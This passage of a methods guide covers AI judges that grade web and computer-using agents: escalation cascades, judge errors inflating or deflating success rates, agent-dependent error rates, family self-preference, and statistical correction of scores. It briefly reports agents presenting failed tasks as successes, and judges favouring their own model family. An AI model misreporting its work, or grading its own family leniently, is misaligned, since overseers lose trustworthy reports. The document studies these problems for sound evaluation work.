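In the running example, suppose a developer uses the judge that rated attempts from 1 to 5, accepts the attempts rated 5, refuses those rated 1 or 2, and has a person review the 213 rated 3 or 4. Those 213 include 60 successes. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the system accepts 120 successes and 17 failures. Accepting every attempt rated 3 or higher without review would also accept 120 successes, but with 170 failures. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 18 hours, whereas grading all 1,000 attempts would take 83.

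A stronger AI judge would be cheaper but less reliable, because it would receive mostly hard cases. On the difficult attempts that Sun and colleagues selected, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 30% of failures and rejected 30% of successes. With the same error rates on the 213 attempts, the combined system would accept 102 successes and 63 failures, for a precision of 62% instead of 88%.

Neither arrangement corrects the first judge's confident mistakes, because those cases never reach the second stage. In this example, they are the 17 failures rated 5 and the 30 successes rated 1 or 2. A developer can estimate how common such mistakes are by having a person check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

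Subramanian measured escalation on pairs of chatbot answers, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the stronger judge. Subramanian set the confidence threshold for escalating a case using 30% of the prompts, and the results below come from the other 70%.

| First judge and benchmark | Share passed to Opus | Accuracy of the combination | Opus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, LLMBar | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| pplx-decider 1.2, LLMBar | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
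| Jev, JudgeBench | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| pplx-decider 1.2, JudgeBench | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% |

On LLMBar, which tests how well answers follow instructions, the combinations cost 15% and 21% as much as using Opus for everything. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions of correctness, the first judges had to escalate many more cases. Escalation saved much less with the weaker Kev-4B, which had to escalate 80% of the LLMBar pairs to come within one point of Opus.

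These savings depend on the first judge being less confident when it is wrong. Jev and pplx-decider distinguished their own correct and incorrect verdicts better than Kev-4B did. But thresholds chosen on a small development set can fail even for strong first judges. On one benchmark, Jev's thresholds passed no cases to Opus. Subramanian didn't test escalation on agents' attempts. In that setting, a shortened record may also hide the evidence that should make a judge uncertain.

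A more thorough verifier can also serve as the second stage. On the attempts that Sun and colleagues collected, *VeriCUA*'s verifier used about 345,000 to 378,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) per attempt, roughly ten times as many as the three comparison judges together. Using it for one attempt in five would add an average of about 72,000 tokens per attempt.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), an early source for attaching statistical guarantees to escalation, concerns language-model judges with provable guarantees of agreement with people. Such a guarantee covers only the verdicts the system gives, so a system could meet it while leaving most attempts undecided. It also treats the human labels as correct, even where annotators have credited unfinished work.

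## How judge errors distort reported success rates

A reported success rate includes the judge's false successes and leaves out its false failures. Write b for the true success rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, as before. Adding the accepted successes and the accepted failures gives the rate a judge can be expected to report:

measured rate = b·r + (1 − b)·f = f + b·J,

where J is Youden's J, or r − f. In the running example this comes to 0.12 + 0.17, so an agent that completes 15% of its tasks gets a score of 29%.

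A larger test doesn't correct the score. With 1,000 attempts, the usual 95% interval around 29% runs from about 26% to 32%. The true rate falls outside this narrow interval because the interval accounts only for chance in which attempts were sampled, not for the judge's errors.

### Where the two errors cancel

False successes add (1 − b) × f to the score and false failures subtract b × (1 − r). The two are equal when

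b = f / (f + 1 − r),

which is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. For the judge in the running example, that is 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%. The judge overstates agents below that point and understates agents above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same threshold for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Their example judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and refuses 10% of correct ones, so its errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%.

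The next table compares the running example's judge with the stricter one from earlier, which accepts 62% of successes and 2% of failures.

| True success rate | Score from the original judge | Score from the stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 5% | 23% | 5% |
| 15% | 29% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 74% | 56% |
| 100% | 80% | 62% |

Both judges have a J of 0.60, but their errors cancel at different true success rates: 50% for the first and 5% for the second. If a developer replaced the first judge with the second, the reported success rate of an agent with a true rate of 15% would drop by 18 points, even though the agent hadn't changed.

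The bottom rows matter more as agents improve. The original judge overstates a 15% success rate by 14 points and understates a 90% rate by 16. Someone who remembers that this judge used to overstate success rates might assume that the reported 74% is also too high and discount it, which would move the estimate further from the truth. Progress near the top is also hard to see, because an agent that halves its failures, going from 90% to 95%, gains only three points in its reported rate, and no agent can be expected to score above 80%.

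For the strict rule-based checkers that Lù and colleagues tested, false successes and false failures cancel out when the agent's true success rate is only about 8%. On the WebArena tasks, experts judged that the agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 55.1% of the time, while the checkers put its success rate at 30.8%.

### Smaller gaps between agents

As noted earlier, a judge with the same error rates for two agents shrinks the difference between their scores to J times the true difference. As long as J is positive, the better agent can still be expected to score higher. (Error rates that vary by agent can reverse the order.)

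Suppose one agent truly completes 15% of its tasks and another 25%. The judge in the running example gives them 29% and 35%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates being compared, the number of tasks each agent must attempt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With perfect grading, n is about 247. With this judge it is about 945, or 3.8 times as many. The smaller gap between the agents' scores accounts for a factor of 1 / J², or 2.8. The rest arises because the scores are closer to 50%, where chance variation is larger. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, the chance of detecting the lead falls from about 87% to 35%. These figures treat the two agents' results as independent, and comparing them task by task can reduce the number of tasks needed. The WebVoyager judge on GPT-4o was weaker, with a J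 of 0.28 on the Browserbase attempts, which would raise the number of tasks almost 13-fold through the smaller gap alone.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tracks one system over time. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a multi-agent system that produced training examples for a small web agent. Six changes raised the system's success rate on WebVoyager from 33% to 60%, according to the team's AI verifiers. When the team compared those verifiers with human judgments, they had accepted 16.7% of failures and rejected 18.4% of successes. At those error rates, J would be 0.65, and the two kinds of error would cancel at a success rate of about 48%, which lies between the two scores. True rates of about 25% and 67% would produce the published figures, so the real gain could be 42 points instead of 27.

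That estimate is shaky, however. The error rates describe how the verifiers performed on training data and may not hold on WebVoyager. They are also consistent with the published agreement rate of 83.3% only if at most about 6% of the attempts compared were successes, which would be an unusual sample.

### Three benchmarks scored again

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with three benchmarks' own judges. The verifier's success rates for Fara-7B and for an agent running on GPT-5 were very different from the judges' rates for the same agents.

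| Benchmark and agent | Attempts | Benchmark's own judge | Universal Verifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 594 | 74.6% | 37.9% | 36.7 points |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 593 | 90.6% | 71.0% | 19.6 points |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 298 | 32.2% | 15.8% | 16.4 points |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 276 | 62.0% | 48.6% | 13.4 points |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 599 | 39.6% | 23.2% | 16.4 points |
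| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 597 | 62.5% | 39.9% | 22.6 points |

The Universal Verifier gave a lower score than the benchmark's own judge every time, and on WebVoyager it cut Fara-7B's score in half. GPT-5 led Fara-7B on WebVoyager by 33 points under the Universal Verifier, but by only 16 under the benchmark's judge. A lenient judge would narrow the gap in this way.

The lower scores may be too low, because the Universal Verifier rejected about a third of the successes on the human-labelled sets. The true rates may lie between the two columns. For Fara-7B on WebVoyager, a true rate of about 50% would reconcile the two scores. If an agent succeeded on 50% of attempts and both judges erred at the rates found on the Browserbase attempts, the Universal Verifier would report 38.5% and the WebVoyager judge 74%, each within a point of the published score. The WebVoyager judge would then have overstated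 the agent's success rate by about 25 points, rather than the 37 points between the two scores. This is only a plausibility check, because the error rates come from attempts on a different benchmark. The in-house error rates fit the two scores much less well.

The check fails for GPT-5. A judge's expected score for any agent can't exceed the judge's recall, but both of GPT-5's WebVoyager scores do. The Universal Verifier gave it 71.0%, though its recall on the Browserbase set was 69%, and the other judge gave it 90.6%, though its recall was 88%. Those recalls rest on 17 successes, so the excess could be chance. But unless GPT-5 completed nearly every task, both judges must have recognised its successes more often than Fara-7B's.

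Browserbase annotators labeled Fara-7B's runs on Online-Mind2Web. Their first labels give a success rate of 27%, which lies between the two judges' scores, and their revised labels give 16%, close to the Universal Verifier's 15.8%. At a true rate this low, the verifier may not understate the agent's success rate, because its false successes and false failures would cancel out at a true rate of about 21%, given its Browserbase error rates.

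Some of the difference on WebTailBench may come from the judges grading different things. When the Universal Verifier scored execution instead of outcome, it passed 39.6% of Fara-7B's attempts and 63.5% of GPT-5's. The benchmark's own judge passed 39.6% and 62.5%. But the two judges disagreed on 24% of Fara-7B's attempts and 28% of GPT-5's, so matching success rates are poor evidence that two judges agree.

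### The 2025 audit of web agents

In early 2025, developers were claiming success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. *An Illusion of Progress?* tested six agents on the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web instead. At least two people labelled each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also graded the attempts with WebJudge, running on two models.

| Agent | Human annotators | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini |
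|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

Lenient judging only partly explains the drop from 90%, because WebVoyager's tasks were also easier than Online-Mind2Web's. A simple agent that ran a Google search and opened one result completed 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks.

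WebJudge overstated the success rates of all six agents when it ran on GPT-4o and understated all six when it ran on o4-mini. Over the six agents together, the published success and agreement rates imply that the GPT-4o version accepted about 20% of failures and rejected 11% of successes, so its errors cancel at a true success rate of about 64%. The o4-mini version accepted about 9% of failures and rejected 23% of successes, so its errors cancel at about 27%. Every agent's true rate lies between those two points, which is why the two versions erred in opposite directions.

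Comparing success rates from different versions of the judge would be misleading. Browser Use scored 40.1% with the GPT-4o judge and SeeAct scored 30.0% with the o4-mini judge, which gives Browser Use an apparent lead of 10 points, but the human annotators rated it slightly below SeeAct.

Scores for two later agents provide an independent test of the formula. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025), which announces the company's own web agent, lists human and WebJudge scores for several systems. Human graders put Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0% and Yutori's Navigator at 78.7%. Using the o4-mini error rates from the audit, the formula predicts WebJudge scores of 56% for Gemini and 62% for Navigator. The published WebJudge scores are 57.3% and 64.7%. The judge understated the success rates of these stronger agents by 12 and 14 points, compared with an average of 3.8 points in the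 audit.

Yutori also lists Claude 4.5 at 55.0% by human grading and 59.3% by WebJudge, which doesn't fit the pattern. But the human score came from Google's announcement of its own agent and the WebJudge score from Yutori's runs, so the human graders and WebJudge probably graded different attempts.

### How the leaderboard grades agents now

Ohio State University's NLP group, which maintains Online-Mind2Web, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading. For the automatic leaderboard, it tells developers to run WebJudge on o4-mini and remove the agent's final response from the record, to guard against false successes.

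The group now outsources the human grading to Careerflow, as Kohli (2026) announced in July in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*. According to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, a leaderboard submission needs both a WebJudge run and a human evaluation, and the human score is the primary one. Several reviewers grade each attempt, and a further check resolves their disagreements. Grading the full set of 300 costs $3,500.

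The error in WebJudge's scores depends on how good the agent is, so no single figure can describe it. Careerflow, which sells the human evaluation, says the scores are "6 to 10% off" the true rate. But the best agents on the human leaderboard now score 97.67% and 97.3%, and with the error rates from the 2025 audit, WebJudge would give such an agent about 75%, more than 20 points too low. Most of the failures it reported would be false, although its scores were within a few points of the true rate for the agents of early 2025.

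Human grading is also uncertain at this level. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports that the company's internal evaluation scored the new agent at 94.5%, before the OSU NLP Group and Careerflow scored it at 97.3%. The scores differ by less than three points, but the first implies about twice as many failures as the second.

Many published scores come from neither official method. Yutori lists GPT-5.4 at 92.8%, which OpenAI reported without disclosing its method, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.1%, which came from a custom judge built by Browserbase. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, an outside tracker, ranks human-graded agents in the same list as agents graded by their developers' own judges.

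The formula implies that a judge that recognises 77% of successes, as WebJudge on o4-mini did in the audit, can't be expected to give any agent a score of 92.8%. The judge that gave that score must have had much higher recall, either in general or on this agent's attempts. Without that judge's false positive rate, nobody can tell how many of the accepted attempts were failures.

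## When error rates differ from one agent to another

The comparisons between agents so far have mostly been based on the assumption that a judge errs equally often on each agent's attempts. Epidemiologists face the same issue when they use an imperfect test to compare how common a disease is in two towns. If the test has the same error rates in both towns, they call its errors *nondifferential misclassification*. The measured difference is then smaller than the true difference but in the same direction, as with agents' scores. If the error rates differ between the towns, the misclassification is *differential*, and the measured difference can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

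Suppose agents A and B each complete 15% of their tasks, and agent C completes 25%. The judge accepts 80% of every agent's successes. It accepts 20% of A's and C's failures, as in the running example, but 30% of B's, which look more finished.

| Agent | True success rate | Failures accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 20% | 29% |
| B | 15% | 30% | 37.5% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 35% |

B appears to be well ahead of A, although they are equally good, and it also beats C, which is better. Running more attempts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. When two agents have the same true success rate b, the gap between their scores is

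(1 − b) × (difference in false positive rates) + b × (difference in recall).

On a hard benchmark the first term dominates. At b = 15%, a 10-point difference in false positive rates moves the scores apart by 8.5 points, while a 10-point difference in recall moves them apart by only 1.5 points. B would score the same as C with a false positive rate of about 27%, so a seven-point difference is enough to cancel a true lead of ten points.

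### A reversed ranking on WebArena

Lù and colleagues report success rates for each of their four agents, measured by experts, by the GPT-4o judge that read the page text, and by the benchmarks' rule-based checkers. The WebArena percentages are consistent with 76 attempts for Llama 3.3 and 78 for each of the other agents.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Judge's excess | Rule-based checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
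| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 (55.1%) | 50 (64.1%) | 7 | 24 (30.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 33 (42.3%) | 39 (50.0%) | 6 | 20 (25.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 26 (33.3%) | 41 (52.6%) | 15 | 23 (29.5%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 17 (22.4%) | 21 (27.6%) | 4 | 14 (18.4%) |

The experts put the GPT-4o agent nine points ahead of Qwen, but the judge put Qwen ahead. That reversal depends on two attempts, so it is weak evidence by itself. The difference in excess credit is larger, since the judge gave Qwen 19 points too many and the GPT-4o agent 8.

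The excess is false successes minus false failures, so it doesn't give either error rate. Across the four agents, the judge made 45 false successes and 13 false failures. If the false failures were spread in proportion to each agent's successes, the judge accepted about 34% of Qwen's failures, 33% of Claude's, 21% of GPT-4o's and 10% of Llama's. Claude's excess is half of Qwen's because Claude had fewer failures for the judge to accept.

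The 11-point difference in excess credit between Qwen and GPT-4o could be due to chance, since with 78 attempts per agent its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 25 points. The other benchmarks add a little evidence that the difference is real. On WorkArena++, the experts counted 16 successes for GPT-4o and 12 for Qwen out of 87 each, while the judge counted 10 for GPT-4o and 13 for Qwen. Over all five benchmarks, GPT-4o led by 9 points in the experts' grades and by about 4 in the judge's. That is a 5-point difference in excess credit, and its interval still includes zero.

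The checkers also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o on WebArena. They passed 13 fewer GPT-4o attempts than the experts did, but only 3 fewer Qwen attempts. Perhaps GPT-4o phrased its answers in ways the scripts weren't written to accept. The experts may also have graded the two agents differently, since only GPT-4o's WebArena attempts had a second grader.

### More false successes for the stronger agent

Rosset and colleagues report the error rates of three benchmarks' own judges separately for Fara-7B and the much stronger GPT-5 agent. They measure these errors against the Universal Verifier's verdicts. The judges' precision can be calculated from the published success and error rates.

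| Benchmark | False positive rate, Fara-7B → GPT-5 | False negative rate, Fara-7B → GPT-5 | Precision, Fara-7B → GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.60 → 0.72 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 50% → 77% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.23 → 0.49 | 0.17 → 0.24 | 41% → 60% |
| WebTailBench | 0.25 → 0.49 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 50% → 53% |

On Online-Mind2Web, the judge marked less than a quarter of Fara-7B's failed attempts as successes, but almost half of GPT-5's. Its precision was still higher for GPT-5, because GPT-5 succeeded on 48.6% of its attempts and Fara-7B on 15.8%. If the false positive rate had stayed at Fara-7B's 0.23, precision for GPT-5 would have been about 76%. A developer who switched from Fara-7B to GPT-5 and monitored only precision would conclude that the judge had improved.

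However, the Universal Verifier's own errors could account for much of this rise. If it erred at the same rates as on the Browserbase set, about 40% of the GPT-5 attempts it marked as failures would really be successes. For Fara-7B, which had few successes to mark wrongly, the share would be only about 5%.

Suppose the Online-Mind2Web judge accepted 88% of true successes and 20% of true failures by either agent, and its errors were independent of the Universal Verifier's. Its apparent false positive rate would be 0.23 for Fara-7B and 0.47 for GPT-5, very close to the published figures, even though its true error rates were the same for both agents. The illustration is rough, because it also implies that the judge rejected 42% of the Fara-7B attempts that the Universal Verifier accepted, and the published figure is 17%. But it shows that these data can't establish a true difference between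 the agents.

Human labels avoid this problem. The next table separates the errors that WebJudge on o4-mini made on two of the agents in the 2025 audit *An Illusion of Progress?*

| | Agent-E | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| True successes, by human label | 84 | 184 |
| Failures accepted | 19 of 216 (9%) | 20 of 116 (17%) |
| Successes refused | 22 of 84 (26%) | 29 of 184 (16%) |

WebJudge accepted a larger share of the stronger agent's failures and rejected a smaller share of its successes. The false positive rate was 8 points higher for the stronger agent (interval about 1 to 16), and recall was 10 points higher (interval about 0 to 21). Cohen's kappa was the same for both agents, so it did not reflect these differences.

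Both differences raised Operator's score. At Agent-E's error rates, Operator would have scored about 49%, but WebJudge gave it 58.3%, close to the human figure of 61.3%. Equal error rates would have shrunk the gap between the two agents, and the unequal rates partly offset that. This won't always happen. For Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Navigator, two stronger agents that Yutori later listed, applying Operator's error rates would give WebJudge scores five or six points above the published ones.

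### Why stronger agents may be harder to grade

One possible reason is that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. To test this, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged all the answers without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

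The second pair of models shares a family, which could contribute to the gap. But nearly all the judges were worse at catching stronger models' errors in all three subjects. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. Recall was only slightly higher for answers from stronger models.

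GPT-4o, the stronger judge, rejected more wrong answers than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage narrowed as the models writing the answers got stronger. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025 and answered questions with one correct answer. The results may not apply to agents, whose failures, such as an unsaved file, can be obvious or hidden for reasons unrelated to how well the agent reasons.

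The evidence from questions doesn't support another possible reason, that a stronger agent completes the easy tasks and so its failures come from harder ones, where a judge might find mistakes more difficult to spot. Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relation between a question's difficulty and the share of wrong answers that judges caught. They also compared models only on questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so differences in which questions the models failed can't explain the main result. Difficulty mostly affected recall, because judges often worked out their own answer and got it wrong on hard questions.

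Weak agents may also fail more obviously, by running out of steps. On WebTailBench, 17.0% of Fara-7B's attempts never terminated, compared with 7.7% of GPT-5's. Even if all of these were failures that the judge rejected, leaving them out would raise the judge's false positive rate only to about 0.32 for Fara-7B and 0.56 for GPT-5, so most of the gap would remain. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 had slightly more unterminated attempts than Fara-7B, so they can't explain the gap there.

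A stronger agent might also write more convincing reports, though in Advani's customer-service data, the rate at which agents presented failures as successes didn't rise consistently with ability. GPT-5 also made fewer invented or contradicted claims per attempt than Fara-7B. WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer, so a persuasive closing message can't explain its higher false positive rate on Operator. The agent's reasoning could still mislead a judge that reads it.

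### Judges and agents from the same family

Language models sometimes overrate their own work (self-preference) or work by other models from the same developer (family preference). OpenAI made GPT-5, Operator and the models behind WebJudge and the Universal Verifier, so neither comparison above can fully separate the effect of an agent's strength from the effect of its relation to the judge.

A judge may give models from its own family higher scores because their work is better, so higher scores alone don't show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges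 also tended to favour other models from their own families.

Two studies of customer-service agents find similar preferences. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four judges score how agents handled complaints, and standardised the scores because the judges used the scale differently. Each judge gave its largest relative advantage to its own model family, though the effect was weakest for GPT-5. The judges scored service quality, so the result doesn't directly measure false successes.

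*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared judges on 25 agent configurations from six providers, using tau2-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and on a 7-point scale the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. The paper attributes the wider gap to self-preference by Opus. But the comparison alone can't show which judge is biased, because GPT-5.5 could be underrating Claude agents or overrating OpenAI's.

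This preference had little effect on the overall ranking. Opus's average scores for the agents had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their success rates on the benchmark's own, mostly deterministic, checks. But the agents ranged widely in ability, and the judge did much worse on close comparisons. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, it ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%), compared with under 1% of pairs further apart. Random guessing would misorder half of the close pairs, and the 95% interval around 31% runs from about 12% to 50%. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, because each agent's success rate is itself an estimate.

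Averaging four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also misordered 27 of the close pairs. Refusing to rank agents whose scores differed by no more than sampling noise worked better, cutting misorderings to 14.8% of the remaining pairs. The close pairs are usually the ones that matter to a developer choosing between two versions of an agent.

Evidence on computer-using agents is mixed. The GPT-4o judge in the WebArena comparison gave more excess credit to Qwen than to GPT-4o, its own model. *VeriCUA* tested four judge designs, all running on Gemini 3 Flash, on WebArena attempts by three agents. It reports balanced accuracy for each, measured against labels from official checkers.

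| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (239 attempts) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (235) | Gemini 3 Flash (241) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA's verifier | 80.3% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
| CUAJudge | 79.8% | 83.4% | 81.9% |
| TRM | 77.0% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| OS-Themis (reduced version) | 69.8% | 79.4% | 74.1% |

Every judge did worst on Claude's attempts. If sharing a model with the agent mainly gave a judge the same blind spots, the judges should have done worst on Gemini 3 Flash. Three of the four judges did better on attempts by the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro than on Flash's, so a more capable agent isn't always harder to grade. But balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the judges were too lenient or too strict with Claude, and the checkers may have made more mistakes on its attempts. The four rows also aren't independent, because the same model judged the same attempts.

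Choosing a judge from another company may not remove the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even models from other families.

### Testing for a difference

Error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier's false acceptance rate has to be measured on errors made by the model it will check, because a verifier may catch random errors well and still miss the ones that model tends to make. Comparing agents likewise requires a labelled sample from each one.

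The developer should draw attempts at random, use the same tasks for every agent, and hide both the agent's identity and the judge's verdict from the human graders. The human labels then give the judge's false positive rate and recall for each agent. The next table shows possible results for agents A and B from the invented example, with 200 labelled attempts per agent.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Difference (95% interval) |
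|---|---|---|---|
| Failures accepted | 34 of 170 (20%) | 51 of 170 (30%) | 10 points (1 to 19) |
| Successes accepted | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 0 points (−20 to 20) |

The developer should calculate an interval for the difference itself, because two agents' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. The simple formula used here is unreliable when there are very few successes or failures, and an interval designed for small counts, such as Newcombe's, is safer.

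The sample contains few successes, so it gives a much less precise estimate of recall than of the false positive rates. That imprecision matters less on a hard benchmark, where few attempts succeed. At a true success rate of 15%, a 20-point difference in recall would create a gap of only 3 points between the agents' scores, while the interval for the false positive rates corresponds to a gap of roughly 1 to 16 points.

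To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 30%, the developer needs about 290 labelled failures per agent, or around 340 attempts. Detecting a difference between 80% and 90% recall with the same probability takes about 196 labelled successes per agent, or around 1,300 attempts. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the error rates are equal. The interval for the difference also has to exclude any value large enough to change the ranking, which was seven points for agents with true success rates of 15% and 25%.

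If the rates differ, the same labels can help explain why. Comparing the agents only on tasks that both failed shows whether the difference arises because one agent failed on harder tasks. Running a second judge from another developer on the same attempts helps test for family preference, because the human labels show which judge is wrong. Until the developer has corrected each agent's score using that agent's error rates, the success rates from the human-labelled samples are a safer basis for ranking the agents.

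## Correcting a measured success rate for known judge errors

A developer who knows a judge's recall and false positive rate can work backwards from an agent's score to its true success rate. As before, the judge accepts on average a share p = f + b·J of the attempts, where b is the true success rate, f is the false positive rate and J is recall (r) minus f. Subtracting f and dividing by J gives

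b = (p − f) / J.

Rogan and Gladen proposed this formula, now known as the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, the judge accepts 29% of attempts. It would accept 20% even if every attempt had failed, so the successes raise the score by 9 points. Each point of true success adds 0.6 points to the score, so the true rate is 9 / 0.6 = 15%. The stricter judge reports 11% for the same agent, and the formula again gives (0.11 − 0.02) / 0.60 = 15%.

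### Where the formula breaks down

Dividing by J magnifies any error in p. An error of one percentage point in p becomes an error of 1.7 points in the estimate if J is 0.60, and ten points if J is 0.10. The formula is undefined when J is zero.

The estimate is negative whenever the judge accepts a smaller share of attempts than its false positive rate. This can easily happen by chance when an agent rarely succeeds. Suppose the judge in the running example grades 100 attempts by an agent with a true success rate of 5%. It should accept 23 on average, but about one time in five it will accept fewer than 20, which makes the estimate negative.

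The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when it uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from peer reviews are similar. On labelled pairs, the model wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so the estimate becomes zero whenever the measured share of similar pairs is below 3.2%. An agent whose estimated success rate is set to zero may still succeed sometimes. Replacing negative estimates also makes the average of many estimates too high, because it raises some of them and lowers none.

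A strongly negative estimate is a sign that the error rates don't apply. For example, Rosset and colleagues give Browserbase error rates for WebJudge on o4-mini, and the benchmark's own WebJudge gave the same agent a success rate of 32.2%. Combining these figures gives (0.322 − 0.40) / (0.88 − 0.40), or −16%. The two versions of WebJudge probably differ, which a developer could miss by replacing −16% with zero.

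The formula also fails when a judge gives every case the same verdict. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge looked for defects in the work of agents that handle real customers' transactions. It flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the measured defect rate is zero, the formula can only return zero or a negative number.

The same paper warns against mixing units. Its judge's recall of about 0.2 is for patterns of defects, but the formula requires recall for individual turns of a conversation. Similarly, a developer correcting a score for whole attempts can't use error rates measured on individual steps.

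### How uncertain the corrected score is

Developers usually have to estimate the error rates from a labelled sample, which adds uncertainty. Let n be the number of attempts that only the judge has graded, and let n_S and n_F be the numbers of labelled successes and failures. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/n_F + b² × r(1 − r)/n_S] / J².

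The first term comes from chance variation in the set of attempts the judge graded. The second comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate and matters most when most attempts fail. The third comes from uncertainty about recall and matters most when most attempts succeed.

Suppose the developer in the running example has human labels for a separate random sample of 200 attempts, with 30 successes and 170 failures.

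| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts graded by the judge | 0.29 × 0.71 / 1,000 = 0.00021 | 20% |
| False positive rate | 0.85² × 0.16 / 170 = 0.00068 | 68% |
| Recall | 0.15² × 0.16 / 30 = 0.00012 | 12% |

The terms add up to 0.00101. Dividing by J² (0.36) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.3 points, so the corrected estimate is 15%, plus or minus about 10 points. If the developer knew the error rates exactly, the margin would be 4.7 points.

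This formula can be too optimistic with small samples. If a judge accepts all 15 labelled successes, its measured recall is 100%, and the third term becomes zero even though 15 attempts can't establish perfect recall. Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjusted interval, which Lang and Reiczigel developed for disease tests:

1. Add one accepted and one refused attempt to the labelled successes, and do the same for the labelled failures.
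2. Add about two accepted and two refused attempts (1.92 of each) to those that only the judge graded.
3. Recalculate p, r, f, J and b from the enlarged counts.
4. Shift the estimate by 2z² × [b × r(1 − r)/n_S − (1 − b) × f(1 − f)/n_F], where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%.

In the running example, recall becomes 25 out of 32 and the false positive rate becomes 35 out of 172. The shift is negligible, and the interval runs from about 4% to 26%.

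Lee and colleagues tested this interval in simulations of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Each run had 1,000 answers graded by the judge and 200 labelled answers, half of them correct. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. The usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate at all but a few of these values, while the adjusted interval contained it about 95% of the time at every value.

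They also tested the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated its error rates from a random tenth of the human votes. The correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six chatbots. Over 100 random splits, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

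These formulas treat attempts as independent. When an agent tries each task several times, the developer can instead resample whole tasks and repeat the correction on each resample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly resamples whole scientific papers 10,000 times, drawing new error rates each time to reflect the uncertainty in its labels.

### Dividing labels between successes and failures

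The mix of labelled successes and failures affects the width of the interval. Lee and colleagues recommend roughly this ratio:

n_F / n_S = (1/p − 1) × √(f / (1 − r)).

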